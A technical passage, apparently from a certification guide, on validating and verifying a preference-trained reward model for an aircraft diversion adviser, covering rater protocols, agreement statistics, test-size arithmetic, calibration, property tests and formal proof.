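The ACAS X standard gives manufacturers the result of the tuning. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that the standard supplies the cost tables and a working implementation in the Julia programming language, whereas TCAS had pseudocode. RTCA, the US standards body that publishes DO-178C, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) is the European edition.

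A manufacturer therefore has a clear, easily verified requirement: given the same inputs, its unit should give the same advice as the standard logic. The manufacturer does not have to justify the penalty for a reversal. The designers and standards committees had already validated the logic by measuring its results. They simulated millions of encounters based on nine months of US radar data and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Katz and colleagues add that two flight-test campaigns flew 279 scripted encounters, and that a nine-month trial in normal operations still led to changes.

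ACAS X is a less complete precedent for approval. The FAA's order setting the minimum standard for such equipment took effect in February 2020, but according to undated FAA slides, no manufacturer had yet applied for approval under it. Europe had no equivalent order at that point. According to minutes published by RTCA (2023), EASA had asked for a corrected edition so that its planned rules could cite a "clean" standard.

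### How far the precedent reaches

The applicant for the diversion adviser can separate validation from verification, as ACAS X does. It can freeze the trained reward model and use those exact weights as the specification for the airborne program, much as Dmitriev and colleagues treat a trained network as low-level requirements. The applicant can then verify the program by checking that its outputs match the model's within a stated tolerance. Validating the weights is much harder than validating the ACAS X table.

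The ACAS X team could count near collisions without asking for opinions, and it could require the new system to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The adviser has no predecessor to compare it with, and its applicant would judge most rankings against more pilots' choices. The ACAS X team could also trace bad behaviour to a named cost, as it did with reversals, whereas none of the network's 6,209 weights stands for "airline base" on its own. Engineers could plot slices of the ACAS X table and look for odd regions. A table for the reward model would need about 10²¹ entries, even with only five values for each of its 30 inputs.

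The ACAS X case remains almost as different from the adviser's when a neural network replaces the table. Researchers have tried this because the table needs more memory than certified avionics can easily provide. Werner and colleagues note that the networks lose some accuracy, and describe a hybrid called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the table's data correct. This is possible because the table contains the right answer for every entry, which pilots' comparisons do not provide.

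The applicant could bring the adviser closer to the precedent by changing what the pilots judge. It could replace the network with about a dozen named penalties, for things like flying time, crosswind and distance to a hospital. It could then run several versions through the same 10,000 simulated diversions and report how much fuel each aircraft landed with, how long each patient took to reach a hospital and how often a crew had to divert again. Pilots, airlines and safety engineers would compare those results, as the experts did for ACAS X. A dozen penalties would probably predict individual pilots' choices less well than a network does, but their relative weights would be written down before the adviser ranked any airports.

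## Collect and qualify the raters' judgments

The pilots' judgments determine the numbers in the applicant's model and supply most of the tests, whether the model is a neural network or a dozen named penalties. The applicant therefore has to choose the pilots carefully and control how they judge.

Under Concept Paper Issue 2, the applicant writes data quality requirements before collecting any data, then verifies the data against them at every step. EASA expects these requirements to cover the data's relevance, origin, accuracy and protection against corruption, and the instructions for labelers. The table shows how the main objectives apply to factual labels and to comparisons.

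| Objective | Runway detector | Diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Photograph runways throughout the ODD | Show pilots situations from throughout the ODD |
| Labelling | Mark the runway's edges according to written instructions | Choose the better option for a stated purpose |
| Correctness | Check the marks against the photograph | Check that the choice is the one the pilot meant to make |
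| Completeness | Include every relevant combination of conditions | Also include pairs in which the factors conflict, such as a closer hospital and a stronger crosswind |
| Representativeness | Match the runways and weather expected in service | Match the diversions expected in service and the pilots who will use the adviser |
| Independence | Keep every test image out of training | Keep every test comparison, and preferably every test pilot, out of training |

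Correctness changes the most. EASA asks for special attention to labels that serve as "ground truth", the answers a model is supposed to reproduce. A comparison has no such answer, so the applicant can only check whether the pilot was qualified, saw the right screen, understood the question and would choose the same option again.

The raters should be representative, as well as the flights. EASA wants data sets to reflect the diversity of end users, such as their accents if the product recognises speech, and it lists reliance on a single source among the causes of error. If all 40 pilots came from one airline, their preference for its bases would look like a general opinion about those airports. If they came from eight airlines, each group would favour its own airline's bases, and the applicant could recognise the pattern as loyalty to a base.

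Filling in missing values, often with an average, is a routine data preparation step that EASA mentions, but it is risky here. Suppose the crosswind was blank on a pilot's screen and an engineer later enters the average of 12 knots. The training data then pair the pilot's choice with a crosswind value the pilot never saw. The applicant should keep the value as "unknown" and train the model on it that way.

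### What the MLEAP project offers

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project, looking for ways to meet such objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes trials on transcripts of air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and the tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones.

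One method, principal component analysis, compresses many features into a two-dimensional plot, where an engineer can look for gaps and clusters. Other methods measure how varied the samples are, or how closely a test set resembles a training set. The consortium found that no method was enough on its own.

These methods suit the situations in the comparisons because they can examine the inputs without knowing which option is right. For example, a plot of the adviser's 30 inputs might show that no pilot was shown a low-fuel diversion at night, but not whether the pilots chose well.

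The consortium also describes a trade-off between representativeness and coverage of rare cases. Suppose one diversion in 200 follows an engine failure over an ocean. A representative set of 20,000 comparisons would contain only 100 about such diversions. The applicant could collect 2,000 of these instead and give each a smaller weight when estimating average performance in service.

The MLEAP Consortium attributes inconsistent labelling to vague guidelines and hurried or unqualified annotators. Better guidelines and training would also help the adviser's applicant, but they would not make all competent pilots choose the same airport. The consortium's report does not cover systems based on reinforcement learning, so its methods can help with the reward model in either version but not with Version 2's policy.

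### Why pilots disagree

Pilots may disagree for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. A pilot may misread a figure or press the wrong button. The screen may lack a fact, so pilots make different assumptions about it. Or pilots may know the same facts but weigh them differently.

The pair on which 29 of 40 pilots chose airport A shows how an applicant could separate these causes. A was half an hour closer but had a strong crosswind, and B had a large hospital nearby. Suppose the applicant shows the pilots the pair again some weeks later, with the two options swapped on the screen. Two pilots who chose A and three who chose B switch, saying they misread the screen the first time, so the count becomes 30 to 10.

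The applicant then tells the pilots that the hospital near A has no heart specialist at night. Twelve of those who preferred A switch to B, and the count becomes 18 to 22. The pilots who still disagree have the same information and stand by their choices. Some give more weight to the extra half hour, and others to the crosswind and the specialist.

A initially led B by 0.97 in Bradley–Terry scores, but B finished ahead by 0.20. Only five pilots had made slips, and correcting these slightly increased A's lead. Supplying the missing fact reversed the ranking. The applicant should therefore add information about specialist care to the pilots' screen and the model's inputs, and ask safety engineers and medical advisers to settle the remaining disagreement in a written requirement.

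Research on language models supports treating these causes separately. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators may disagree because a question is ambiguous, because their values differ, or because someone made a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models irrelevant patterns, such as text formatting. The developers could avoid this by first writing down what each preference was about.

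For the adviser, this means telling pilots what "better" refers to. If some pilots choose the best outcome for the people aboard and others also consider the airline's costs, the model will learn a mixture that nobody intended.

### How often raters agree

Early work on language models gives a rough range for agreement between raters. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons between summaries. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found about 73% agreement among the people who labelled the training data and 77% among a separate group.

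More recent figures are not much higher. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 randomly selected samples. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which shows that high agreement does not require human judgment or even a correct answer.

Raters also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

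One way to interpret the 68% is to suppose that a person has a settled preference but picks the other option one time in five. Ignoring ties, that person makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. The 68% is a rough estimate, since 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even if they are treated as independent. Airline pilots may well be more consistent about diversions than the public is about chatbots, but the applicant has to measure this.

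Removing a few poor raters probably won't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently each annotator in a data set judged similar items. Most were more consistent than a random baseline, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators. Any cut-off for excluding a pilot is therefore partly arbitrary, and the applicant should choose it before seeing the results.

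The reward model is also likely to be least reliable where the pilots disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores correlated substantially less with human ratings on examples with high disagreement.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the labels were "fully supported". Judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time, so the models achieved only a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance.

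Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, and it works for any number of raters even if some skip items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose four pilots judge five pairs of airports, with one airport in each pair nearer than the other.

| Comparison | Chose nearer | Chose farther | Pairs of pilots who disagree |
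|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 9 of 30 |

The observed disagreement is 9/30, or 30%. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 20 choices differ when drawn at random, regardless of which comparison they came from. This is 2 × 15 × 5 / (20 × 19), or 39.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.395, or 0.24, although the pilots agreed 70% of the time.

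Alpha depends on how the applicant codes the choices. Suppose the nearer airport was on the left of the screen in comparisons 1, 3 and 5 and on the right in the other two. If the applicant codes the same 20 choices by side, there are 9 lefts and 11 rights. The expected disagreement rises to 52.1% and alpha rises to 0.42.

Coding by side tests whether the pilots agree more than people tossing coins, while coding by distance tests whether they agree more than people who tend to choose the nearer airport. The distance test is harder and more useful for the adviser, because a rule that always picked the nearer airport would match 75% of these choices without any training. The applicant should report both figures and explain the coding.

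Krippendorff's usual guideline is an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 0.701 for preferences labelled by a small group of PhD students. Its developers also removed 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree on them. Removing contested cases raises alpha without making anyone more reliable, so the applicant should calculate alpha before removing any.

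However, an authority should not make a high alpha a condition of approval. If pilots disagree about how to weigh a shorter flight against a lighter crosswind, a low alpha is an accurate result. The MLEAP Consortium considers agreement the closest available estimate of a task's difficulty, but "too distant a proxy" for efficient use in calculations. Agreement is more useful for finding pairs that need investigation.

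### What averaging removes and what it hides

Asking more pilots reduces the effect of slips. Suppose a comparison has a clear answer and each of five pilots, working alone, gets it wrong 15% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err:

10 × 0.15³ × 0.85² + 5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85 + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.027

The majority's error rate is about 2.7%, and with eleven pilots it would be about 0.3%.

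This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose that in one comparison in twenty, the screen omits a crucial fact, so every pilot chooses wrongly. A majority of five is then wrong about 7.5% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 5.3%. Adding more pilots cannot bring the rate below 5%. These comparisons would also raise the agreement figures, because every pilot makes the same mistake.

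Averaging can also hide a minority that is right. Suppose 37 of 40 pilots prefer a coastal airport to an inland one. The other three have flown to the coastal airport and know that a southerly wind over a nearby ridge causes violent downdraughts on the approach, which the weather report does not mention.

If the applicant records only the majority's choice, the three objections disappear from the record. If it keeps all 40 choices, the Bradley–Terry formula still scores the coastal airport 2.5 higher. Requirement 6 in the adviser's specification makes the problem worse, because more than 75% of the panel prefer the coastal airport and the model therefore has to give it the higher score.

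More sophisticated statistics may not help. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a family of methods, dating from 1979, that estimate each annotator's reliability and infer one true label. These methods help correct accidental errors, but here they would probably treat the three best-informed pilots as unreliable. The MLEAP Consortium tried Cleanlab, which looks for mislabelled samples, and such a tool could flag those pilots' choices for removal.

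*Judging with Confidence* predicts the whole distribution of human judgments instead of a single answer. For this pair, a perfect prediction would be 92.5% to 7.5%. It would preserve the minority's share but not the reason for their choice, and it would still rank the coastal airport first.

The applicant therefore needs to collect the raters' reasons as well as their choices. If a pilot reports a specific hazard, a safety engineer can check it against terrain data, incident reports and the airport's information. If the hazard is real, the applicant can add it to the model's inputs or write a rule that excludes the airport in a southerly wind. The minority may also be mistaken, for example because the airport has since moved its approach path, and the engineer would find that out from the same check.

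### Test pilots' ratings as evidence

Aviation authorities already accept some expert judgments as evidence. Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly it in a particular task. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) set out the ten-point scale that many test pilots still use.

Before the flight, engineers define a task and two standards of performance, called desired and adequate. For example, holding altitude within 50 feet might be desired and within 100 feet adequate. After flying the task, the pilot works through three questions:

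| Question | Rating if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 |
| Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | 7 to 9 |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | 4 to 6 |

Three yeses lead to a rating from 1 to 3, where 1 is best. Within each range, the pilot picks the number whose description best fits the aircraft's deficiencies and the effort needed to compensate for them. A rating of 4, for example, means that minor but annoying deficiencies require moderate compensation to achieve the desired performance. Pilots also explain their ratings in comments, which engineers need in order to fix the aircraft.

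The FAA has its own handling qualities rating method, in an appendix to its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018). Pilots rate handling as satisfactory, adequate or controllable. The lowest acceptable rating depends on the probability of the particular combination of system failure, flight condition and turbulence, so handling that would be unacceptable in ordinary flight may be acceptable after a very unlikely failure. The applicant can use the pilots' ratings as part of its evidence of compliance.

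Trained pilots still rate the same aircraft differently on the same task. As a rule of thumb, engineers expect their ratings to vary by about one point either side of the average. A wider spread is a reason to check whether the pilots flew the task in the same way. The US Army's helicopter standard, ADS-33, calls for averaging the ratings of at least three pilots.

A larger panel of pilots is less likely to misrate an aircraft by chance. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a very large group of pilots would rate the aircraft 3.0 on average. A panel of three would average more than 3.5, the limit for the best level under ADS-33, about 19% of the time. A panel of twelve would do so about 4% of the time.

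### How far the precedent reaches

The adviser's applicant can copy much of this discipline, including trained judges, set tasks, fixed questions and written comments, but its pilots are doing a different job.

| | Handling qualities rating | Comparison for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What the pilot judges | An aircraft or simulator the pilot has just flown | Two options described on a screen |
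| Standard | Desired and adequate performance, set in advance | Whichever option seems better |
| Other evidence | Recordings of how accurately the pilot flew | None about how either diversion would have ended |
| Meaning of the answer | A place on a scale with fixed descriptions | An order between two options |
| Use of the answer | Accept the design or send it back for changes | Determine the design |
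| Effect of a wrong answer | A bad design may pass, unless another pilot or test catches it | Training adjusts the scores to fit the wrong answer |

The greatest difference is in how the answers are used. A test pilot's overly generous rating does not change the aircraft, so the next pilot can still find the fault. The adviser, however, is trained on its raters' answers, so if they are too generous towards windy airports, the model learns the same bias. The authority can accept the comparisons as evidence of what the pilots prefer, but should not treat them as approval of the finished product, which did not exist when the pilots chose.

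The precedent fits better once the adviser exists. Pilots could then fly set diversions in a simulator and rate the advice against standards written beforehand. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a similar approach, in which people judge whether a system's outputs are acceptable, for tasks where nobody can list all the correct answers in advance. It suggests considering such methods for low-criticality applications. At DAL C, the applicant should plan to combine them with other evidence.

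### A rater protocol for the diversion adviser

The applicant has paid for 20,000 judgments and must decide how to spread them. If all 40 pilots judged every pair, the data would cover only 500 pairs. If each pair went to a single pilot, the applicant would never see two pilots disagree. Each pilot's 500 judgments could be divided like this:

| Use | Per pilot | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with a different pair each time | 400 | 16,000 |
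| Validation, with a different pair each time | 50 | 2,000 |
| Common pairs, judged by all 40 pilots | 25 | 1,000 |
| Repeats of the pilot's own earlier comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |

This leaves no judgments for testing, so the applicant recruits a second group of 40 pilots. Each of them judges 50 pairs that nobody else sees, which provides 2,000 test comparisons, and another 50 pairs that the whole group judges, which can be used to check requirement 6. Using different pilots, as well as separate test data, prevents a model from passing by learning the habits of the people who trained it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also used each participant for either training or testing, but not both.

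The numbers in the following protocol are assumptions that the applicant would have to justify to the authority:

1. **Agree on the rules first.** Before the first session, write down the purpose of the comparisons, the grounds for excluding a judgment and the way to calculate agreement. The purpose might read "the best outcome for the people aboard, ignoring cost to the airline".
2. **Recruit for variety.** Take no more than five pilots from any airline in each group, and include captains and first officers with experience of different regions. All of them must be qualified on the aircraft type.
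3. **Train pilots to use the screen.** Give each pilot 20 practice comparisons and check that they read the fuel, wind and flying time correctly. Do not reject pilots because their choices differ from the majority's.
4. **Show what the model will receive.** Display the same 30 inputs, mark missing values as unknown, and vary which option appears on the left. Hide the airports' names while the pilots choose, so that their choices do not depend on knowledge the model lacks.
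5. **Offer more than two answers.** Let pilots answer "no real difference" or "cannot judge from this information". If many choose the second of these for the same kind of flight, the screen probably lacks something important.
6. **Keep the judgments independent.** Limit sessions to 50 comparisons and do not let pilots discuss cases until everyone has finished. Wait at least three weeks before repeating a comparison, and swap the sides.
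7. **Investigate disagreement.** For each common pair on which fewer than 30 pilots agree, look for slips, then supply any missing facts and ask again. Refer what remains to the people responsible for the specification. If pilots reverse more than 15% of the choices they first called clear, correct the screen or the instructions and collect that batch again.
8. **Keep individual choices.** Train on each pilot's own choice instead of a majority label. Keep excluded judgments on file with the reason, so that an auditor can repeat the calculations with and without them.
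9. **Handle hazards separately.** After each choice, reveal the airports' names and ask whether the pilot knows of a danger that the screen did not show. A safety engineer investigates every report, even if only one pilot makes it, and records the evidence for accepting or rejecting it.
10. **Set a review date.** EASA asks how confident the applicant is that the data apply to the period of intended use. Repeat the common pairs with new pilots every two years, or sooner if procedures or aircraft change, and investigate any pair on which the majority has moved.

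## Verify the reward model against its specification

The applicant has a trained reward model, six requirements and a second group of 40 pilots whose judgments it kept out of training. Only requirement 6 depends directly on those judgments, so the other five take much less effort to verify.

| Requirement | Suitable check | Needs pilots' answers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: exclude plans that land below the legal fuel reserve | Ordinary software tests | No |
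| 2 and 3: more fuel never lowers a score, more crosswind never raises one | Property tests, then formal proof | No |
| 4 and 5: predicted shares of pilots for a nearby hospital and for an airline base | Property tests | Only to confirm that predicted shares match real ones |
| 6: agree with the panel when at least 75% of it prefer an option | Comparison with the panel | Yes |

Before running any of these checks, the applicant needs to know the maximum acceptable error rate for the model, which should come from the safety assessment.

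### From a failure condition to an error rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that current guidance does not explain how to turn a safety objective into a performance target for a learned model. He works through an example, a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign:

1. The hazard assessment grades a faulty warning as minor, which allows about one per 1,000 flight hours.
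2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this because a flight meets two signs on average, leaving 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.
4. If the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ that it misses seven or more out of 12. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

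Pai then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that it would take 26,393 independent test images to show that the error rate is low enough.

The network is allowed to miss one image in ten only because it gets twelve attempts at each sign, and the calculation treats those attempts as independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. If glare hid the sign in all twelve, a 10% miss rate per image could become a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit. He therefore uses the calculation only to set the requirement, and wants the applicant to verify the system on realistic image sequences.

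The diversion adviser gets only one attempt, because running the same model again on the same flight produces the same scores. The applicant therefore cannot spread the target over several tries. The adviser's failure condition is classified as major, which allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. If crews need a diversion once in 1,000 flight hours, and every seriously wrong ranking counts as a failure even when the crew notices it, the adviser may be seriously wrong in no more than one diversion out of 100.

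An authority could object to giving credit for the rarity of diversions, since the adviser exists for those flights. Without that credit, the limit would be one wrong ranking in 100,000. The applicant should settle which limit applies before it plans tests, because the two differ by a factor of 1,000.

### How many tests a target needs

If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the applicant sees no failures in n tests, it can say with 95% confidence that

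failure rate < 3/n

The applicant needs about 300 tests without a failure to support a failure rate limit of one in 100, and about 300,000 to support a limit of one in 100,000. If the model fails once, those numbers rise to about 475 and 475,000.

A program can check 300,000 crosswind tests in seconds, but pilots could not judge that many pairs of airports. Each test pilot makes 100 judgments under the protocol, so the applicant would need 3,000 pilots even if one opinion per pair were enough. The tests also have to be independent and resemble the flights on which crews will use the adviser. If an engineer generates 300,000 situations from 50 recorded storms, the sample still contains only 50 storms.

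By the same arithmetic, showing that a component fails no more than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described. They also rejected the common workaround of building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, because this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. So if two reward models trained on different pilots each fail once in 100 diversions, the applicant cannot assume that both fail together only once in 10,000.

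At DAL C the numbers are smaller but still hard to meet. Durand and colleagues set a limit of one failure per 10,000 approaches for a runway detector. Their test set had 3,488 real images from nine flights. Even if the images had been independent and the detector had made no errors, the test would have supported a limit of only about nine failures per 10,000. They turned to simulation, using an algorithm that concentrates test cases near the conditions where the detector starts to fail. A deliberately short run gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%, 58 times the limit. They suggested, among other remedies, switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

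Simulation helps when the task is to locate a runway, because the simulation file contains the runway's position and a program can check every answer against it. A program could not check answers this way for a simulated diversion.

### Held-out accuracy with noisy labels

The first check is to compare the model's predictions with the 2,000 test comparisons from the second group of pilots. The model's accuracy needs a baseline. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, describes a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, although always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% correct. The applicant should therefore report how well a rule such as "choose the nearest airport" does on the same test.

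It also needs to allow for mistakes in the labels. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, but 15% of the recorded choices are wrong at random. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = true accuracy × 0.85 + (1 − true accuracy) × 0.15

| True accuracy | Measured, if 15% of labels are wrong | Measured, if 12% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
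| 99% | 84.3% | 87.2% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 84.2% |

If 15% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that errs in 1% of comparisons and one that errs in 5% differ by less than three percentage points in their agreement with the labels. With 2,000 test comparisons, the sampling error on each result is about 1.6 points either way. The applicant also has to know the label error rate, because agreement of about 84% fits both a model that is 99% right with 15% bad labels and a model that is 95% right with 12% bad labels.

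The 1,000 repeated comparisons from the training group give an estimate of that rate, if the test pilots slip as often as that group. Given the combined uncertainty in both measurements, a result of 84.3% shows only that the true accuracy is probably above about 95%. Repeats also don't reveal mistakes that a pilot makes the same way both times. The applicant could not show from this evidence that the model meets a limit of one error in 100.

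More accurate labels help more than additional ones. If each label is the majority choice of five pilots, it is wrong about 2.7% of the time. The two models then score 96.4% and 92.6%, and the result depends much less on the exact error rate.

The panel for requirement 6 has the cleanest labels, since all 40 pilots judge each pair, but it covers only 50 pairs. Suppose 30 of those reach the 75% threshold and the model agrees with the panel on all 30. By the 3/n rule, the model might still fail requirement 6 in up to one case in ten. To lower this limit to one in 100, the applicant would need 300 qualifying pairs. If 60% of pairs qualify, as before, the 40 pilots would each have to judge 500 pairs. That would take 20,000 judgments, as many as the whole original data set.

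### From pairs to the top of the list

Pairwise accuracy can also overstate how well a model picks the best option. Five airports make ten pairs. A model that orders nine of the ten pairs correctly on every flight has 90% accuracy, but the pair it gets wrong could always be the best airport and the second best. The model would then recommend the second-best airport every time, even if all but the best were poor.

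Viola works out the largest average loss that a given accuracy allows. Write K for the number of options, and measure the loss as a fraction of the full range from worst outcome to best:

largest average loss = (1 − accuracy) × K(K − 1)/2

With five options, a model needs 99.5% pairwise accuracy to guarantee an average loss of no more than 5%. At 95% accuracy, the guaranteed limit rises to 50%. A typical model with the same accuracy would lose far less, but a certification argument based on pairwise accuracy alone must assume the worst case. The applicant should therefore also count how often the panel clearly rejects the top-ranked airport.

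### What benchmark scores predict

Most published evidence on reward models comes from chatbots. On most of its 1,865 prompts, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one good answer out of four, where guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at judging whether an answer followed a precise instruction.

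Two experiments then tested whether these scores predict success in use. In one, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 finished answers, much as Version 1 of the adviser chooses from a list of standard plans. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen answers, at 0.87. In the other, 17 reward models each trained a policy, as in Version 2. Low scores partly predicted poor policies, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring models trained poor policies because their base model differed from the policy's.

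Later work mostly confirms that a reward model's accuracy is only weakly linked to training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The reward models' accuracy rankings correlated with the language models' improvement at less than 0.4, and sometimes negatively. They explain that some errors do more harm than others. An undeserved low score does no harm if the policy rarely gives that answer, but an undeserved high score can ruin the result. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark scores, but one improved the policy and the other made its performance collapse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher benchmark score did not always lead to a better policy, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation among the top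 models of its time.

Even the encouraging figure of 0.87 may not apply to the adviser, because Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers and avoided subjective preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested preferences that differ from person to person, and its rankings had a correlation of only 0.26 with success at choosing from a list. *DualEval* (2026) compared reward models with human choices between chatbot answers. A public model picked the answer people preferred 57% to 71% of the time, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one did so 72% to 88% of the time.

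The percentages are a poor guide for a cockpit adviser, because the adviser has 30 inputs and a narrow ODD, while a chatbot's reward model has to judge any text. But results from robotics give little reason to expect a large improvement. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 between its own robot reward model and human ratings, depending on the format of the judgment.

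Viola's bound doesn't depend on text, so the mathematics carries over to aviation. The difference between choosing from a list and training a policy also carries over. An authority could give test accuracy some weight for Version 1, but for Version 2 it should ask for tests of the policy itself.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted shares match the real ones. Among all pairs for which it predicts 73%, about 73% of pilots should choose the favoured airport. Requirements 4 and 5 are written as predicted shares, so they depend on calibration. A prediction that 52% of pilots will favour an airline base means little if the true figure is 65%.

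Unlike accuracy, calibration treats disagreement among pilots as something to predict instead of an error. But it is a weak test on its own. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is useless, yet it is perfectly calibrated if the better airport appears equally often on each side of the screen. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but the match was imperfect.

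A model can also be calibrated on average but wrong for every kind of flight. Valentin (2022) shows this with a small example in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*. Suppose the adviser predicts 70% for 1,000 medical and 1,000 technical diversions, and the real shares are 80% and 60%. The overall figure is exactly right, but the prediction is 10 points too low for medical diversions and 10 points too high for technical ones. Valentin therefore proposes testing calibration within meaningful subgroups.

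Dividing the test data into subgroups widens the margin of error. If the applicant sorts 2,000 test comparisons into ten bands of predicted share, each band has about 200, and the margin of error near 73% is about 6 points. Splitting each band by the four reasons for diverting in the ODD leaves about 50 comparisons per group and a margin of about 12 points. That is enough to detect a gross error in medical diversions but not to confirm a limit as fine as 52%.

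### Property tests and robustness

A property test compares two runs of the model, so it doesn't need a known correct score. For requirement 3, a program picks a situation in the ODD, records the score, adds a knot of crosswind and checks that the score has not risen. Every failure it finds is a real breach of the requirement, because the test uses no labels that could be wrong.

For requirements 4 and 5, the program should compare the otherwise equal airports at night, at long range and with one engine out, because a base can have no effect on a network's output for a short flight but determine it for a long one.

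Robustness tests add realistic errors to the inputs. Suppose the reported wind can be off by 3 knots and the estimated flying time by 2 minutes. The program varies both within those limits and records whenever the top airport changes. As with rounding, a swap is harmless if the original gap was 0.1. But a gap of 1.5 corresponds to a prediction that 82% of pilots would agree with the ranking, so a swap there shows that the ranking was far less secure than the gap suggested.

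New combinations of familiar conditions need a separate test. The comparisons may include night landings and engine failures, but never both together. Valentin suggests withholding some combinations from training, then testing the model on them. The applicant could train a copy of the model without the comparisons that combine night with low fuel, then test how well it predicts pilots' choices in those comparisons. If it predicts them poorly, the applicant has grounds for excluding other untested combinations from the ODD.

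### Proof for every input

Under Requirement 3, more crosswind must never raise a score. Passing 300,000 tests does not prove that this holds for untested inputs. Formal verification tries to prove a property mathematically for all inputs in a range.

This is possible for networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Between the points where units switch on or off, the network is just a weighted sum. Suppose all inputs except the crosswind w are fixed, and the score is

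2 − 0.04w − 0.06 × max(0, w − 20) + 0.12 × max(0, w − 30)

Below 20 knots, each extra knot of crosswind lowers the score by 0.04. Between 20 and 30 knots, it lowers the score by 0.10. Above 30 knots, it raises the score by 0.02, so the model breaks requirement 3. Tests that stopped at 30 knots would miss this. If the last weight were 0.08, all three slopes would be negative and the requirement would hold for every crosswind in the ODD, including untested values.

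The adviser's network has 128 hidden units, each either on or off, and the other 29 inputs vary too. Verification tools avoid checking every combination by calculating limits for whole groups of cases and splitting a group only when its limits don't show whether the property holds. If a property fails, the tool also produces an example of the failure. Durand and colleagues report that other researchers had applied such tools to the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. But in 2023 Durand and colleagues judged the tools too slow for realistic vision networks and used statistical tests for their own runway detector.

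Size is less of an obstacle for the adviser, since its network is small enough for these tools. The applicant has to run the proof on the converted network installed on the aircraft, because rounding the weights can turn a slope of −0.001 into a positive one. Formal proof could settle requirements 2 and 3, and also 4 and 5 if the applicant rewrites predicted shares as score gaps. It cannot settle requirement 6, which has no mathematical statement apart from the panel's answers.

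### Measuring the distance between reward models

The applicant will often want to compare two reward models, such as this year's release and last year's. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's would include harmless differences, such as a different zero point or potential-based shaping.

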